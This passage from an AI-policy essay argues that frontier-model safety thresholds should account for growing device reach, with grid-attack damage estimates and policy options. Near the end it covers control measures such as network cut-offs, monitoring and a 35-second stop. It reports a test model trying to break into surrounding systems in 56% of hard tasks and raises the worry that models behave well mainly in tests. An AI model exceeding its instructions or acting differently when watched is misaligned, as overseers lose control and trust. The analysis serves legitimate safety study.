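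The drift argument is therefore weakest for simple break-ins and strongest where the model contributes a scarce ability, such as finding a new flaw in a manufacturer's cloud, watching video from thousands of cameras at once, or working out which parts of a grid are weak at a given moment. In each case, the benefit of the extra ability grows with the number of reachable devices. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open the related question of how to count help that is small for each attacker but adds up across many novices.

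### Whether the devices can do enough harm

Safety policies cover only very serious harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the number of open devices seems too small to matter at that scale. Nobody could plausibly do that much harm with the roughly 22,000 open camera feeds that Zukas counted, so I think the number of open cameras should not affect a capability threshold for now.

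Whether reaching high-power appliances would meet a capability threshold depends on the definition of serious harm. One definition requires "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework for the EU and California uses a much lower bar, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the British simulation, about 340,000 heaters would cause the grid to cut off 5% of demand, or nearly 2,000 MW. Assuming each undelivered megawatt-hour cost customers $20,000, the damage would reach $1 billion after about 25 hours and $200 billion, roughly the start of the higher range, after about seven months.

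Operators would normally restore power much sooner than that, so reaching even the lower threshold would require an unusually long outage or repeated attacks. A complete grid collapse would do far more damage, but the studies in the previous section disagree about how likely that is. An attacker could also cause deaths with far fewer devices by targeting industrial controllers, but nobody has good data on how many of these control something dangerous.

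So this objection shows that frontier safety policy shouldn't cover every exposed device. It doesn't rule out counting the few kinds of device that could meet the lower bar, using the units suggested earlier, such as megawatts per grid.

### Whether the counts are too noisy

Published counts are a poor basis for rules that take effect automatically, because a change in counting method can look like growth. If a count alone could force a developer to withdraw a model, the developer would dispute every change in method, and the scanning company would face pressure over its figures.

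A count could instead trigger a review, which needs much less accuracy. Suppose the developer reviews its thresholds whenever the measured number of usable devices has risen by more than 50% since the last review, and the growth figure has a standard error of 23%, as in the earlier example. If the true number had risen by 14%, the count would trigger a false alarm about 9% of the time. If the true number had doubled, the count would trigger a review about 86% of the time. A false alarm would take some staff time, and a missed doubling would probably show up in the next year's count.

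The evidence about models' abilities is also noisy, and developers act on it anyway. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Policies that allow for this much doubt about a model can presumably allow for similar doubt about the devices it can reach.

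### Models that anyone can download

A developer's policy doesn't bind somebody who runs another developer's model on their own computer. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones on security tasks. If that gap persists, a company that adjusts its threshold to account for growing reach would delay a determined attacker by a few months at most.

Competition also weakens the thresholds themselves. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally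 dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and its own protections stay stronger. Google may also take rivals' weaker safeguards into account.

I think this objection is largely right about attackers who choose their own model. It is weaker for agents that act beyond their instructions, because most people use company-run agents, which are subject to the company's safeguards.

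Drift also matters more for downloadable models in that developers can't recall them. If reach grows, a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but not to copies that people have already downloaded. If the number of reachable devices doubles over the next five years, the harm that someone could do with today's downloadable models may double as well. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore consider the reach it expects over several years, as well as reach at release.

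### Fixing devices instead

Restricting a model affects all its users, including defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. Fixing devices avoids this problem and also protects against attackers who don't use AI. DJI's patches and the American water utilities' clean-up show that this approach can work on a large scale.

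Finding the owners of exposed industrial equipment is harder than paying to secure it. The work itself looks cheap. Censys counts over 40,000 exposed industrial hosts in the United States, and if a technician's visit cost $1,000 per host, securing all of them would cost around $40 million.

For most exposed devices, then, repair is the better first response. It works less well for equipment that stays in use for decades and for flaws that have no patch. It also can't reduce the number of devices that owners have deliberately connected to agents, because those devices have nothing to repair. In those cases the agent's developer can do more than the device's maker, by limiting what the agent does with its permissions.

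### Four ways to respond

The options would have different effects two years later in the invented country, when the model can switch on 1,080 MW and the limit is 1,000 MW.

| Option | Result at the second date |
|---|---|
| Keep the capability threshold fixed | The model scores 9%, below 16.7%, so nothing happens |
| State the threshold as risk | The estimate is over the limit, so the developer has to add safeguards |
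| Help society adapt | Owners or makers secure about 27,000 of the 360,000 usable devices, which brings the total below 1,000 MW |
| Re-test when reach grows | The number of reachable devices has doubled, which prompts a review that finds the problem |
| Limit agents' network access | The developer's own agents can't reach the devices, but a stranger with a downloaded model still can |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, discuss limits stated directly as risk, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit needs no adjustment as reach grows, because anyone who recalculates the risk has to use the current number of devices. But any errors in that number, in the takeover rate and in the harm per device carry over into the risk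 estimate. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to decide most cases, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. As reach grows, a company would have to set those capability thresholds again from time to time. The case for using risk thresholds directly would be much stronger if independent teams given the same model and device data arrived at similar estimates.

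*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues for reducing the harm that results from a given ability once many people have it. It expects control over the models themselves to become less feasible as more developers can build them. It divides the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For connected heaters, these could be makers' limits on how many can switch on at once, fast batteries added by grid operators, and plans for restoring power quickly. The paper presents such measures as a supplement to safeguards on models. The best evidence that they work would come from the annual index's fixed agent. If that agent's takeover rate fell after a new rule or repair campaign, and didn't fall in places without one, the measures would probably be working.

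Regular re-testing would require the smallest change to current policies. Anthropic already reports on risk every three to six months whether or not it has released a new model, and Google reviews its framework at least once a year. None of the companies links these reviews to a count of devices. OpenAI could do so simply through its framework for the EU, under which it already records the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". It could add a condition such as "an agent can switch on more than 1,000 MW in any one grid" and check it against an annual index. OpenAI could also change its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it announced in August that it was rewriting, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Re-testing would be worth the effort if the harm a fixed model could do changed noticeably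 from year to year, but not if the index stayed within its margin of error for several years.

Developers have adopted limits on network access faster than any other option, mostly because of their own accidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the approach from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but most of the attacks in Swinea and colleagues' tests took less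 than a minute, so an agent could finish some of them before it was stopped.

These limits reduce the reachable share r directly, and they work even if nobody knows how capable the model is. They are harder to apply after release because customers want agents that can use the internet. A home assistant could be limited to contacting its owner's smart-home system, but it would still have access to every device the owner had granted it.

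OpenAI's tests give mixed evidence on how much these network limits matter. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of tests with very hard or impossible tasks, while Astra never tried. If Astra behaves the same way in real work, network limits will rarely be needed to stop an agent that goes beyond its instructions, but the limits may be the only safeguard that still works if models behave well mainly in tests.
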